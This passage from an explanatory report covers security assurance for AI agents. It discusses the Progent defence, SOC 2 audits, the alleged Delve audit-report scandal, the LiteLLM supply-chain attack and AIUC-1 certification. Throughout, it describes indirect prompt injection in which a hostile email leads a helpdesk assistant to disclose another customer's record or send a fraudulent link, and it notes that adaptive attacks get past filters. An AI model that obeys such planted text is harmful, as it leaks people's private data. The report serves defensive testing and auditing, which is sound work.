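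In the Slack setting, the agent completed fewer than half as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. An agent that does less for its user probably also does less for an attacker, so the lost function may explain some of the agent's resistance to attacks. Progent also made the agent call a language model about 15 times as often per task.

The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. They are open about its limits and suggest next testing an attack that uses only permitted actions. On the helpdesk platform, a rule that lets the assistant write to customers would also let it send them a link to a fraudulent website. To block the link, the vendor would need another rule about what a reply may contain.

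### Rules that an auditor can read

An auditor can check whether the vendor tested the model, who wrote the attacks, how many attempts they made and whether they revised the attacks that failed. But the auditor can't tell from documents how well the model resists attack. The test results are still an estimate for one model and one set of attackers. The NCSC argues that models lack a built-in boundary between instructions and data, which is another reason to expect that some untested attack will work.

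A rule that the assistant may send a customer's record only to that customer is much easier to audit. The rule is part of the vendor's software, so the auditor can read it, see who has permission to change it and sample the year's changes. A tester can confirm that the interpreter blocks a forbidden message. This result should still hold after the vendor replaces the model, provided the rule and the software around it stay the same.

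Auditors may soon see more such rules. In a January notice requesting information on the security of AI agents, the US standards agency NIST listed limited privileges and agent design patterns among the measures organisations have begun to use (Federal Register, 2026).

The auditor would also have to examine the assumptions behind the rule. One is that every route out of the system passes through the check. If the vendor adds a button that exports a conversation to a spreadsheet without going through the interpreter, the rule no longer protects the records in that conversation. Another is that the labels are accurate, which the auditor could test by comparing the labels on 25 customer records with the customers' names. If a language model writes the rules, as in Progent, the auditor needs to see the rules in force on the day and the text the model had been given when it wrote them.

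The platform can also collect evidence about approval steps by recording how many replies employees approved, how many they rejected and how long they looked at each one. If an employee approved 300 replies in ten minutes, the approval step gave no protection.

Auditors have a reason to return after a vendor adds a defence that removes useful functions, because the vendor may later relax it. Suppose the helpdesk vendor introduces the rule on customer records, and its clients complain that the assistant can no longer answer a husband who asks about his wife's parcel. The vendor might add an exception for people at the same address, then one for business accounts, then a setting that lets each client turn the rule off. Each change could go through proper review. The auditor should ask for the list of exceptions and the number of clients that have turned the rule off, because for those clients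 the vendor is again relying on the model's resistance to prompt injection.

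## Delve: when the audit report itself is in doubt

A SOC 2 report is useful only if an auditor carried out the tests it lists. In March 2026 an anonymous customer of Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, alleged that auditors had signed hundreds of reports without carrying out the tests. Delve denied this, but within weeks it apologised to its customers and stopped automating work connected with audits. By early October no court or regulator appeared to have ruled publicly on whether the reports were false.

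Delve's two founders met as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and started the company in 2023. Y Combinator, which invests in young start-ups, backed the company, and Delve raised $32 million in July 2025. Delve promised to get companies through SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 in days instead of months, using AI for much of the work. It claims more than 1,700 customers.

### How compliance software works

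A company preparing for SOC 2 without compliance software may have to send its auditor dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. The software connects to the company's systems and collects much of this evidence automatically. For the helpdesk vendor, it could check every night whether all 40 employees use two-factor login and show the auditor the results on a dashboard. It also provides draft policies and a list of unfinished tasks.

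For a control like two-factor login, the software can provide better evidence than a person because it checks every account every night, while an auditor who looks at 25 accounts in December learns little about June. Automation also lowers the cost, which matters most to a small firm that needs a report to win its first large customer. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants who perform these examinations agree that the tools save time. Accounting Today's *SOC 2 reports reimagined*, an opinion piece, predicts that the audits will keep getting easier, faster and cheaper, and argues for combining the tools with accountants' expertise.

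Other controls are harder to automate. Software can store the minutes of a March meeting about prompt injection between the helpdesk vendor's managers, but it can't establish that the meeting took place. If the software supplied pre-written minutes and an employee clicked to accept them, the dashboard would look the same as if the managers had met. An auditor could find out by asking the managers what they discussed.

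The auditor may have little incentive to ask questions. Most compliance software companies are not accounting firms and can't sign a SOC 2 report, so some refer their customers to a network of accounting firms, often small ones. A firm that gets most of its clients this way could lose them if it works slowly or finds too many faults, so its auditors may do little more than look at the software's dashboard. KPMG cites undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to auditors' independence in such referral arrangements.

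### DeepDelver's evidence

In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers, saying that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, that the links led to drafts, and that their audit reports were still valid.

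On 18 March 2026, DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), an analysis of the leaked files. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who worked for one of Delve's customers and compared notes with people at others.

The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them contained the same sentence about automatic device scans. This proves little by itself, because companies with similar controls may describe them in the same words. It is harder to explain why all 259 Type 2 reports contained the conclusion that certain controls could not be tested because the company had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key roles and no departing customers. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report. If each company had only a 2% chance of losing a customer during its audit period, independently of the others, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about 0.5%.

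Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results before the customer had described its business. Another draft had random letters such as "sdf" in place of the company's details, apparently from someone at Delve trying out the software. Because an honest accounting firm might also start from a template and correct the results after testing, DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports. It found that for a company called Ziina, the only difference was the auditor's digital signature.

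DeepDelver also says that customers using the product could adopt ready-made board minutes and a list of ten standard risks. A helpdesk vendor that accepted such a list would have a risk assessment on file without having thought about its own AI assistant.

During negotiations, Delve cut its price for SOC 2 from $15,000 to $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. DeepDelver's company received an automated vulnerability scan instead, but its public security page, which Delve hosted, listed a penetration test.

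DeepDelver published the leaked reports, so anyone can check the claims about their wording. DeepDelver also admits that its own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies, and because this admission is embarrassing, it makes the account of the product more credible. The claim that auditors tested nothing is weaker, because DeepDelver did not see the auditors at work and infers this mainly from the reports' wording.

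### Delve's two replies

Delve first replied on 20 March, according to TechInformed. The table sets the main allegations beside the answers in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|
| Delve writes the auditors' conclusions | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
| Hundreds of customers received nearly the same report | Shared standards lead to similar wording, and auditors supply the templates |
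| Delve provides fake minutes and other evidence | These are templates that customers must review and edit |
| The audit firms are "certification mills" that sign without checking | The firms are established and accredited, and other compliance platforms use them too |
| The product has little automation | It supports more than 120 automated integrations |

Delve says the customer edits a draft report before the auditors independently test the controls. That order would be harmless if the draft left the test results blank, but the leaked drafts contained results, and Delve did not explain why.

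The second reply, about two weeks later, was more conciliatory. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik conceded that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and halting any automation that interacted with audit work. It also offered every active customer a free re-audit and penetration test. These steps are easier to reconcile with DeepDelver's account than with the first denial, though a company might take them just to calm its customers.

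Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. If so, that is a reason to distrust the attacker's selection of material. But he described the stolen document as Delve's own audit tracking spreadsheet, which confirms that it was genuine. He said the posts used fabricated claims and took data out of context, but he did not identify any leaked report that had been altered.

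### Investors, customers and a lawsuit

Y Combinator has cut ties with Delve. UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, a university's digest of TechCrunch's reporting, quotes Delve's chief operating officer, Selin Kocalar, confirming the split. Insight Partners, which led the $32 million investment, deleted posts about it and later restored the main one. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, an article in the business magazine Inc., reports that technology companies also distanced themselves from Delve. All of these firms had reputations to protect, so their decisions are weak evidence about what the auditors did.

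Delve's customers could face serious consequences. Some process Americans' health data, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), and a false report could lead them to believe that they comply with federal privacy law when they don't. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable.

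Five workers and job applicants have sued the recruiting company Mercor, along with Delve and LiteLLM, in federal court over a data breach in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*. They make the unproven claim that all three companies negligently failed to protect personal information, and they want to represent other people affected.

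### What the LiteLLM attack adds

LiteLLM is a gateway through which a program can use language models from many companies. The helpdesk vendor might use it to switch its assistant between models. On 24 March 2026, six days after DeepDelver's post, programmers discovered malicious code in two new versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site where Python programmers download packages. The code stole cloud credentials and other keys, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. A bug in the code crashed people's machines, which led to the attack's discovery.

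TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attack was probably caught within hours. But the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, gives a later estimate of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines affected.

On 25 March LiteLLM was still advertising SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications on its website, and TechCrunch reported that it had used Delve for both. Five days later LiteLLM announced that it would be recertified under both standards. TechInformed notes that the post did not mention Delve.

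LiteLLM's customers therefore had good reason to doubt its certifications, but the attack doesn't show that LiteLLM's own reports were false or that a better audit would have kept the attackers out. A thorough auditor would have asked who could publish a new version of LiteLLM, what protected their accounts, and how the company checked the outside software it depended on. The answers might have led LiteLLM to tighten its security. But the OECD summary attributes the malicious code to a compromised dependency, and a dependency that was safe throughout the audit period can be compromised a month later.

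Doubts about one report can also extend to others. If the helpdesk vendor used LiteLLM, the vendor's auditor might have accepted LiteLLM's SOC 2 report as evidence that the vendor checks its suppliers. Even if the vendor's own report was prepared honestly, it could then depend partly on tests that nobody had done.

### The AICPA's warning and its guidance to peer reviewers

Accountants had described the problem before DeepDelver's post. Journal of Accountancy published its warning about "fast and easy" reports on 1 February 2026, in an article that does not mention Delve. In it, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said some reports are so alike that any five would be identical except for the client's logo. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, warned that accountants can be liable for false claims others make on their behalf, such as a software company's promise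 of a favourable result.

In May the AICPA gave new guidance to its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accounting firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that an audit firm that doesn't adapt its work to each client may produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Such examinations don't meet professional standards, and a reviewer should class them as "nonconforming".

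A reviewer who reads a single file could easily miss this, because a copied report may look reasonable on its own. Under the guidance, reviewers should ask how the firm uses compliance software and whether its deadlines are realistic. If the risk looks high, they may select several examinations, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with earlier years' reports. A firm with nonconforming work may have to change its quality controls or have an outsider review its completed examinations. The AICPA also planned, from 1 June, to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work.

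This procedure is well suited to detecting the pattern DeepDelver alleges, since five copies of one template would be obvious side by side. It is less useful to a buyer who has to decide this month, because a firm may sign many reports before its next review.

### How a reader can check a report

A buyer can begin by checking the auditor. SOC2Auditors, a small website on the subject, recommends looking up the firm's licence with the state board of accountancy and its enrolment in the AICPA's peer review programme. The licence number should belong to the firm named on the cover. In one leaked draft, DeepDelver found one firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number. The buyer can also check whether the firm has enough auditors for the number of reports it signs. If a firm has ten auditors who each work 230 days a year and it signs 1,000 reports a year, each report gets about 2.3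 days of one auditor's time.

The tests in a report should cover every category that the system description claims. The leaked report for Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, was unusual because the company had written its own detailed description. That description claimed all five SOC 2 categories, but according to DeepDelver the controls and tests covered only security. A buyer can catch this by checking that the report lists tests for each category the vendor claims.

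The buyer needs the start and end dates of the audit period and the date the vendor began using the controls. DeepDelver's company had not set up its existing employees on Delve when its period began, and Delve allegedly marked their training and background checks as complete anyway. *The Delve Scandal*, a Mondaq article on vendor management, adds the question of what has changed since the report. For the helpdesk vendor, those changes include the launch of the assistant.

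A report with no exceptions needs as much scrutiny as one with some, because "no exceptions" may mean either that the auditor tested a control and it worked or that nothing happened during the period to test it on. The buyer should count the untested controls separately and ask whether the reason is plausible. For example, a company with thousands of clients almost certainly lost one during the year, so a control for departing clients should have been testable. The testing methods also matter, since a rushed auditor may rely mostly on what the vendor's staff said. SOC2Auditors acknowledges that a report can pass all these checks and still be based on shallow work.

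In *SOC Reports* (2026), the accounting firm AAFCPAs considers broad, template-like descriptions of controls a major warning sign. The helpdesk vendor's report should mention the support address, the search of customer records and the company that supplies the language model. If the same text could describe a payroll service, the buyer can ask the vendor for the record of one control, such as the last quarterly access review.

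## AIUC-1 and the proposed SOC 2 criteria: assurance that names prompt attacks

An auditor can follow every SOC 2 rule without ever sending the helpdesk assistant a hostile email. AIUC-1, a certification scheme launched in 2025 for AI agents, does require tests with prompt injection. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, wrote the standard and runs the scheme. In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with AIUC and later that month proposed adding prompt manipulation to the points of focus in SOC 2.

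### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so a buyer needs to know which version a vendor met. The January 2026 version has 49 requirements in six domains, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*.

| Domain | Requirements | One of them, applied to the helpdesk assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | The assistant can see only the information its task needs |
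| Security | 9 | Outside specialists attack it with prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | The vendor tests important changes before release |
| Reliability | 4 | Outside specialists test whether it misuses its tools |
| Accountability | 15 | The vendor keeps logs of what the assistant did |
| Society | 2 | The assistant has guardrails against helping with cyberattacks |

The data and privacy requirement is more demanding than an ordinary access review because the vendor has to limit the agent's access by context as well as by the user's role. For example, the agent could lose access to other customers' records while it handles a stranger's email.

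Under the reliability requirements, the vendor must prevent tool calls that take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. However, the vendor has considerable influence over that scope. If it documents that the assistant may search any record on an employee's behalf, a search for Maria's record is within scope even when a stranger's email caused it. Only sending her record to the stranger in a reply would clearly break the rule.

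AIUC gives examples of the evidence it expects in its *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. For an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund, the evidence includes the settings that determine which tools the agent may use, limits on the rate or value of its transactions, and records of its tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its scope.

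The helpdesk vendor could supply similar evidence, such as settings that restrict the assistant to the record search and outgoing mail, with a limit of five searches per email. That limit would stop an attacker from copying the whole customer database through one email, but not from obtaining a single record. In AIUC's example, human approval of sensitive actions is an optional, supplemental control, so a buyer shouldn't assume that an employee approves a certified assistant's replies.

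AIUC-1 also includes real-time filtering of incoming text and monitoring for prompt injection. In 2025 experiments by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks got past most such filters, so a buyer should pay more attention to the limits on the agent's tools.

#### The wording on tests

myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* reproduces one of the testing requirements. It is mandatory, and obliges the vendor to appoint "expert third-parties" to evaluate the agent's tool calls at least every three months. The vendor has to keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence. The test report must cover the risks tested, the method, the findings and the deadlines for repairs.

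The requirement to test has no pass mark. If the helpdesk assistant sends out a made-up customer's record in 5 of 200 tests, the vendor can still meet the requirement by documenting the failures and tracking the repairs. The auditor would then have to decide whether the vendor meets the separate requirement to prevent such actions, and might reasonably conclude that it does not.

CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes the prompt injection requirement as a duty to run an adversarial testing programme, and LatticeFlow AI's version adds that qualified outsiders should do the testing. Neither says how often to test for prompt injection, although both give three months for tests of tool calls, invented facts and harmful answers. The certificate as a whole remains valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. A buyer should check that each quarter's tests included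 prompt injection, and that some of the hostile text arrived in emails.

### Who tests, who audits and how often

AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an accounting firm or certification body examines the vendor's other evidence. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor, responsible for collecting audit evidence and writing detailed reports. BSI offers an audit of operational controls for the scheme. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November.

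According to Sensiba, AIUC-1 auditors review the agent's production code, configuration and logs as well as policies. An auditor could read the helpdesk platform's code to see whether the limit of five searches applies to every email or only to those an employee has marked as suspicious. The auditor could also check the logs to see whether the limit had ever stopped a search.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by a company that sells an AI agent for customer service, describes four stages:

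1. The vendor and the certifiers agree which product the certificate will cover and set up an environment for the tests.
2. The vendor gathers its evidence and fills any gaps.
3. The testers attack the agent and look for invented answers and unsafe tool calls. The vendor reduces the weaknesses they find.
4. The auditor completes the report, and AIUC issues the certificate.

The process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks. Repairs come before the final report, so a buyer should ask for the results from before and after the repairs.

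A certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months. This clearly improves on an annual penetration test, but it can still leave a gap. Suppose AIUC tests the helpdesk assistant in early January and early April, and the vendor switches to another language model in February. For about two months, buyers would have only the vendor's own tests of the new model.

CompliancePoint's restatement includes internal testing before the release of changes that require formal review. The vendor documents which changes require that review, so it could list a new model but leave out edits to the assistant's standing instructions.

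In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends a stricter approach. It says a targeted reassessment should follow changes such as a new model version, edited prompts, new data sources or tools, and different permissions or approval thresholds. This advice is about financial institutions, so a vendor can't lose an AIUC-1 certificate for ignoring it. But a buyer could copy the list into a contract and require the vendor to repeat the relevant tests after each change.

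AIUC also argues that testing only the underlying model can't show whether an organisation properly controls the agent it built. The helpdesk vendor therefore couldn't rely on the low attack success rates that a model company publishes.

### What published certificates disclose

Two published notices illustrate what a buyer can learn about a certified agent without asking for the full report. One is the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), an entry in the organisation's public list of security assessments. The other is a press release by Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to audit and advisory firms.

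| Detail | Alpharun, July 2025 | Fieldguide, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A platform for sales coaching and quality checks; no particular agent named | Field Agents |
| Version of AIUC-1 | 1.0 | Not given |
| Version of the agent | Not given | Not given |
| Tools the agent could use | Not given | Not given |
| Number of attacks | Not given | "Thousands" of scenarios for certification in general |
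| Pass mark or attack success rate | Not given | Not given |

The sentence about "thousands" of adversarial scenarios in Fieldguide's press release is one Schellman had used three months earlier to describe AIUC-1 as a whole, so it does not count the attacks on Fieldguide's agents. If a vendor faced 3,000 scenarios, many might concern offensive answers or invented facts, and perhaps only 200 would involve hostile text in an email. A clean result would then be no more reassuring about the helpdesk attack than a penetration test in which 200 hostile emails failed.

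The same sentence describes the scenarios as "derived from real-world incidents". This makes them more realistic than invented ones, but known incidents can become a fixed list. The buyer should find out whether the testers revised the attacks that failed.

Alpharun's entry also shows why the date matters. It records a certificate created or renewed on 21 July 2025. Certificates are valid for 12 months, so this one would have had to be renewed by July 2026. A buyer who found the entry that autumn would have to ask Alpharun for a current certificate and the latest quarterly results.

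According to Fin, certified companies receive a much fuller audit report with the auditor's attestation and the test results. Vendors may share it privately. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, found in August that the AI coding company Cursor had added AIUC-1 to its security page and was offering its certificates and reports on request. The lack of detail in public notices therefore does not prove that the tests were poor. Vendors also have a legitimate reason not to publish attacks that nearly worked.

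Fieldguide's press release may still give buyers the wrong impression, because it quotes AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani as saying that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Fin's guide is more careful. It says the certificate, like a SOC 2 report or penetration test, provides evidence but doesn't guarantee that an agent will always be secure.

### The vendor's choice of scope

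Zeltser, the security executive who criticised the incentives in SOC 2, finds some of the same problems in AIUC-1 in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor chooses its auditor, as it would for SOC 2, and also decides which agent to certify. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", he writes, so the vendor can choose which tools, data and settings the certificate covers. A helpdesk vendor might certify an assistant that only drafts replies, then sell most clients a version that also sends them.

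The scope also affects how many requirements apply. According to CompliancePoint, an internal agent with limited access to data has to meet fewer requirements than a customer service agent with access to sensitive data. The helpdesk assistant could be hard to classify. Its vendor might call it internal because only support employees use it, but anyone with an email account can write text that it will read. For prompt injection, the auditor should consider who can supply text to the model as well as who can log in.

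AIUC offered the Financial Stability Board a definition that would make this discretion harder to abuse. It distinguishes an AI agent from the *agentic system* around it, which can include the prompts, data, tools, permissions and human oversight. A certificate for the helpdesk assistant's whole agentic system would cover its connection to the support address. Buyers can seek the same information by asking for a list of everything the assistant reads and every action it can take.

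Zeltser warns that a vendor can satisfy some requirements with documents alone, particularly in the safety and society domains. He advises buyers to look for the specific tests behind those claims and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. He also recommends checking for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the vendor's management of AI, because AIUC-1 focuses on the agent.

### AIUC's conflicting roles

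AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Other schemes divide these jobs. For ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations write the standard, certify companies and accredit the certifiers. Before accrediting the audit firm Sensiba, AIUC observed the firm's audit of Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. This was a check on the auditor's work, but AIUC also had an interest in the scheme's growth.

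Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more vendors seek certificates, and vendors may avoid a scheme that fails too many of them. AIUC also needs certified agents to insure. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

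AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If AIUC certifies and insures a weak agent, the agent's failures will cost AIUC money. An ordinary certifier might lose some reputation after a bad decision, but it doesn't normally pay for the customer's loss.

How well this works depends on the amounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC earns $80,000 a year from certifying and insuring a vendor, and would pay $1 million if the vendor's agent caused a covered loss. With a 2% chance of such a loss in a year, AIUC would pay $20,000 a year on average, so certifying the vendor would still be profitable. AIUC would expect to lose money only if the chance were above 8%. The insurance would discourage it from certifying a very dangerous agent, but might not make it reject one with a smaller weakness that still matters to a buyer.

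The incentive is weaker if the certified vendor buys no insurance from AIUC, or if other insurers bear most of the loss. Some harms also never lead to a claim, so they cost the insurer nothing. For example, if the helpdesk assistant sends a woman's address to a stranger, she may not find out, and the vendor's logs would look normal.

AIUC's central role also has advantages. Because AIUC runs the technical tests itself, a vendor can't choose a lenient tester, though it can choose a lenient auditor. An auditor who signed reports without testing anything, as Delve's auditors allegedly did, could overlook a false policy or an incomplete log, but AIUC would still have to run the attacks. AIUC could also learn from insurance claims which test results predict real losses, information that most certifiers don't have.

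A buyer can reduce its dependence on AIUC by asking for a penetration test from a firm with no financial interest in the certificate. If the firm extracts a customer's record from a recently certified assistant, the buyer learns that the assistant can leak data and that certification did not rule this out.

### The AICPA's joint offering with AIUC

The AICPA and AIUC describe their October offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

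The combination makes sense because each examination can catch problems the other might miss. A SOC 2 auditor who checks how the helpdesk vendor reviews its accounts might find a forgotten administrator login like the one at McHire. AIUC's testers might find that a hostile email can make the assistant disclose a record.

This works only if the two parts cover the same product. The SOC 2 report might cover the whole helpdesk platform from January to December, while AIUC tested a version of the assistant that the vendor replaced in October. A buyer would need to compare the system description with the scope of the AIUC-1 certificate, including the model version and tools.

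An accountant signs the SOC 2 opinion, whereas AIUC runs its own attack tests and issues its own certificate. Before treating a package that combines the two as an accountant's opinion on prompt injection, the buyer should check whether the accountant examined those tests or only confirmed that the vendor had passed them.

The partnership with an established professional body makes AIUC-1 more credible, because its claim to be a standard had previously rested mainly on AIUC's own authority. But AIUC still has a conflict of interest. Removing it would require someone else to take over some of AIUC's roles, such as accrediting auditors or running the tests.

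### The proposed 2027 criteria

The AICPA published its draft of new Trust Services Criteria in late October 2026. According to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, it would combine overlapping criteria, remove unnecessary ones and add requirements in areas that need more attention. It also contains new points of focus on

- AI governance;
- monitoring of models;
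- prompt manipulation;
- data poisoning;
- disclosure that an output comes from AI;
- management of training data;
- risks from automated decisions.

The term "prompt manipulation" could cover both direct and indirect prompt injection, or even jailbreaking, so a helpdesk vendor might address it without testing its product against a hostile email. Comments on the draft close on 15 January 2027, so buyers and security specialists can still ask the AICPA to explicitly mention text from emails, documents and web pages.

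Model monitoring could help with changes between audits. If the model company updates the model behind the assistant, the helpdesk vendor could resend its collection of hostile emails and compare the results with last month's. But another vendor might monitor only response times and customer satisfaction. Both could call their work model monitoring, so a buyer would have to look at the controls and tests in the report.

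#### What a point of focus can compel

Adding prompt manipulation to the points of focus will make the subject harder to ignore, but it will not require every auditor to order an attack test if points of focus remain illustrations rather than requirements.

Suppose two helpdesk vendors undergo an examination under the new criteria. The first has no record of considering hostile emails, and its managers say the model company handles such matters. The auditor can point to the new guidance and ask how the vendor identified the risks to its promise to keep customers' records private. If the vendor has no good answer, the auditor may conclude that its risk assessment does not meet the criterion, and the report could then contain an exception or a qualified opinion.

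The second vendor has listed prompt injection in its risk register and run a filter all year. It might receive a clean opinion, because the auditor could not use the point of focus to require a test with 3,000 hostile emails or an attack success rate below 0.1%.

Auditors measure controls against the vendor's promises, so the new point of focus may have the most effect on vendors that have made specific promises. If a vendor promises in its contracts that hostile emails won't make the assistant disclose data, the auditor would have good reason to ask for tests of the assistant or a rule in the software that blocks such disclosures.

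#### When buyers will see the change

If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. If the helpdesk vendor's next examination starts in January 2028 and covers that calendar year, the buyer would probably receive the report in early 2029, more than two years after the AICPA published the draft. A vendor with a three-month audit period could have a report much sooner.

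Vendors may also adopt the criteria early, and a buyer could ask for this in a contract. The buyer should check which edition the auditor used, because reports under the old and new criteria will circulate at the same time. An early report might also come from an auditor with little experience of the new points of focus. The final text may differ from the draft, since the AICPA has yet to consider the comments.

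### How vendors describe AI features

In November 2026, the AICPA opened a related consultation on proposed updates to the rules for describing the system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). These rules could matter as much to a buyer as the points of focus, because an auditor has no reason to test an AI assistant that the description leaves out.

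Under the present rules, the helpdesk vendor has to describe its software and data, but it might mention the assistant only as one feature of the platform. A reader would learn more from a description that identified

- the company that supplies the model;
- the kinds of text the assistant reads, including emails from strangers;
- the records it can search;
- the actions it can take without an employee's approval.

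With these details, a buyer could see that a stranger's text and other customers' records enter the same context. The AICPA would help buyers considerably if the revised criteria required these details for AI features that can act on their own.

A vendor can describe what its assistant is allowed to do without publishing the assistant's standing instructions or filter settings. Vendors may object that such descriptions would help attackers, and AIUC-1 itself includes a requirement not to disclose too much technical detail about AI systems. But a SOC 2 report goes to a limited group of readers, and an attacker can guess that a helpdesk assistant reads email.

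### Other AI security schemes

The Cloud Security Alliance bases its STAR for AI assurance programme on its AI Controls Matrix. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* direct auditors to look for records of attack tests by independent specialists and to confirm that an independent audit takes place at least every 12 months. The Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* are less strict and call for adversarial testing "where applicable". The helpdesk vendor would struggle to argue that such testing doesn't apply to an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

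The Alliance helped develop AIUC-1 and lists AIUC-1 certificates in its registry, so it isn't a neutral competitor to AIUC. The overlap could spare vendors some duplicated work, but two favourable entries in that registry may not reflect two independent judgements.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a draft in 2025, is guidance on the risks that AI and cybersecurity create for each other. Zeltser includes it in his comparison of AIUC-1 with other frameworks. A vendor can use the profile to plan its security work but can't be certified against it. The table compares these schemes with the proposed SOC 2 criteria.

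| Scheme | Names prompt injection | Requires an attack on the product | Sets a pass mark | Requires retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes | No common figure in the published requirements | Technical tests at least every three months |
| Proposed 2027 SOC 2 criteria | "Prompt manipulation", as a point of focus | Not through a point of focus | No | Depends on the vendor's controls |
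| AI Controls Matrix, used for STAR for AI | Yes, in the auditing guidelines | Auditors look for attack tests; the implementation guidelines add "where applicable" | No | Independent audit at least yearly, and new assessments after significant changes |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Covers AI security risks as guidance | No, because it is guidance | No | No |

HITRUST, best known for security certification in American healthcare, also offers an AI security certification that adds AI requirements to its ordinary assessments. A buyer can ask the same four questions about it.

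A common pass mark would be difficult to set fairly. An attack success rate of 1% could be excellent against skilled attackers who revised their emails for a month, but poor against a public list of attacks from the previous year. The same rate would also matter more for an assistant that can send out customers' addresses than for one that recommends help pages. If every scheme required a rate below 1%, vendors would have a reason to prefer tests with easy attacks.

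The buyer can set a more useful limit in its own contract. For the helpdesk platform, it could require testers to attack with hostile emails, revise the attempts that fail, and use the same model and settings that the buyer will use. The contract could also treat any email that obtains another customer's record as a serious fault. The vendor would then have to restrict the assistant's access until its engineers have fixed the cause and the testers have tried new versions of the attack.
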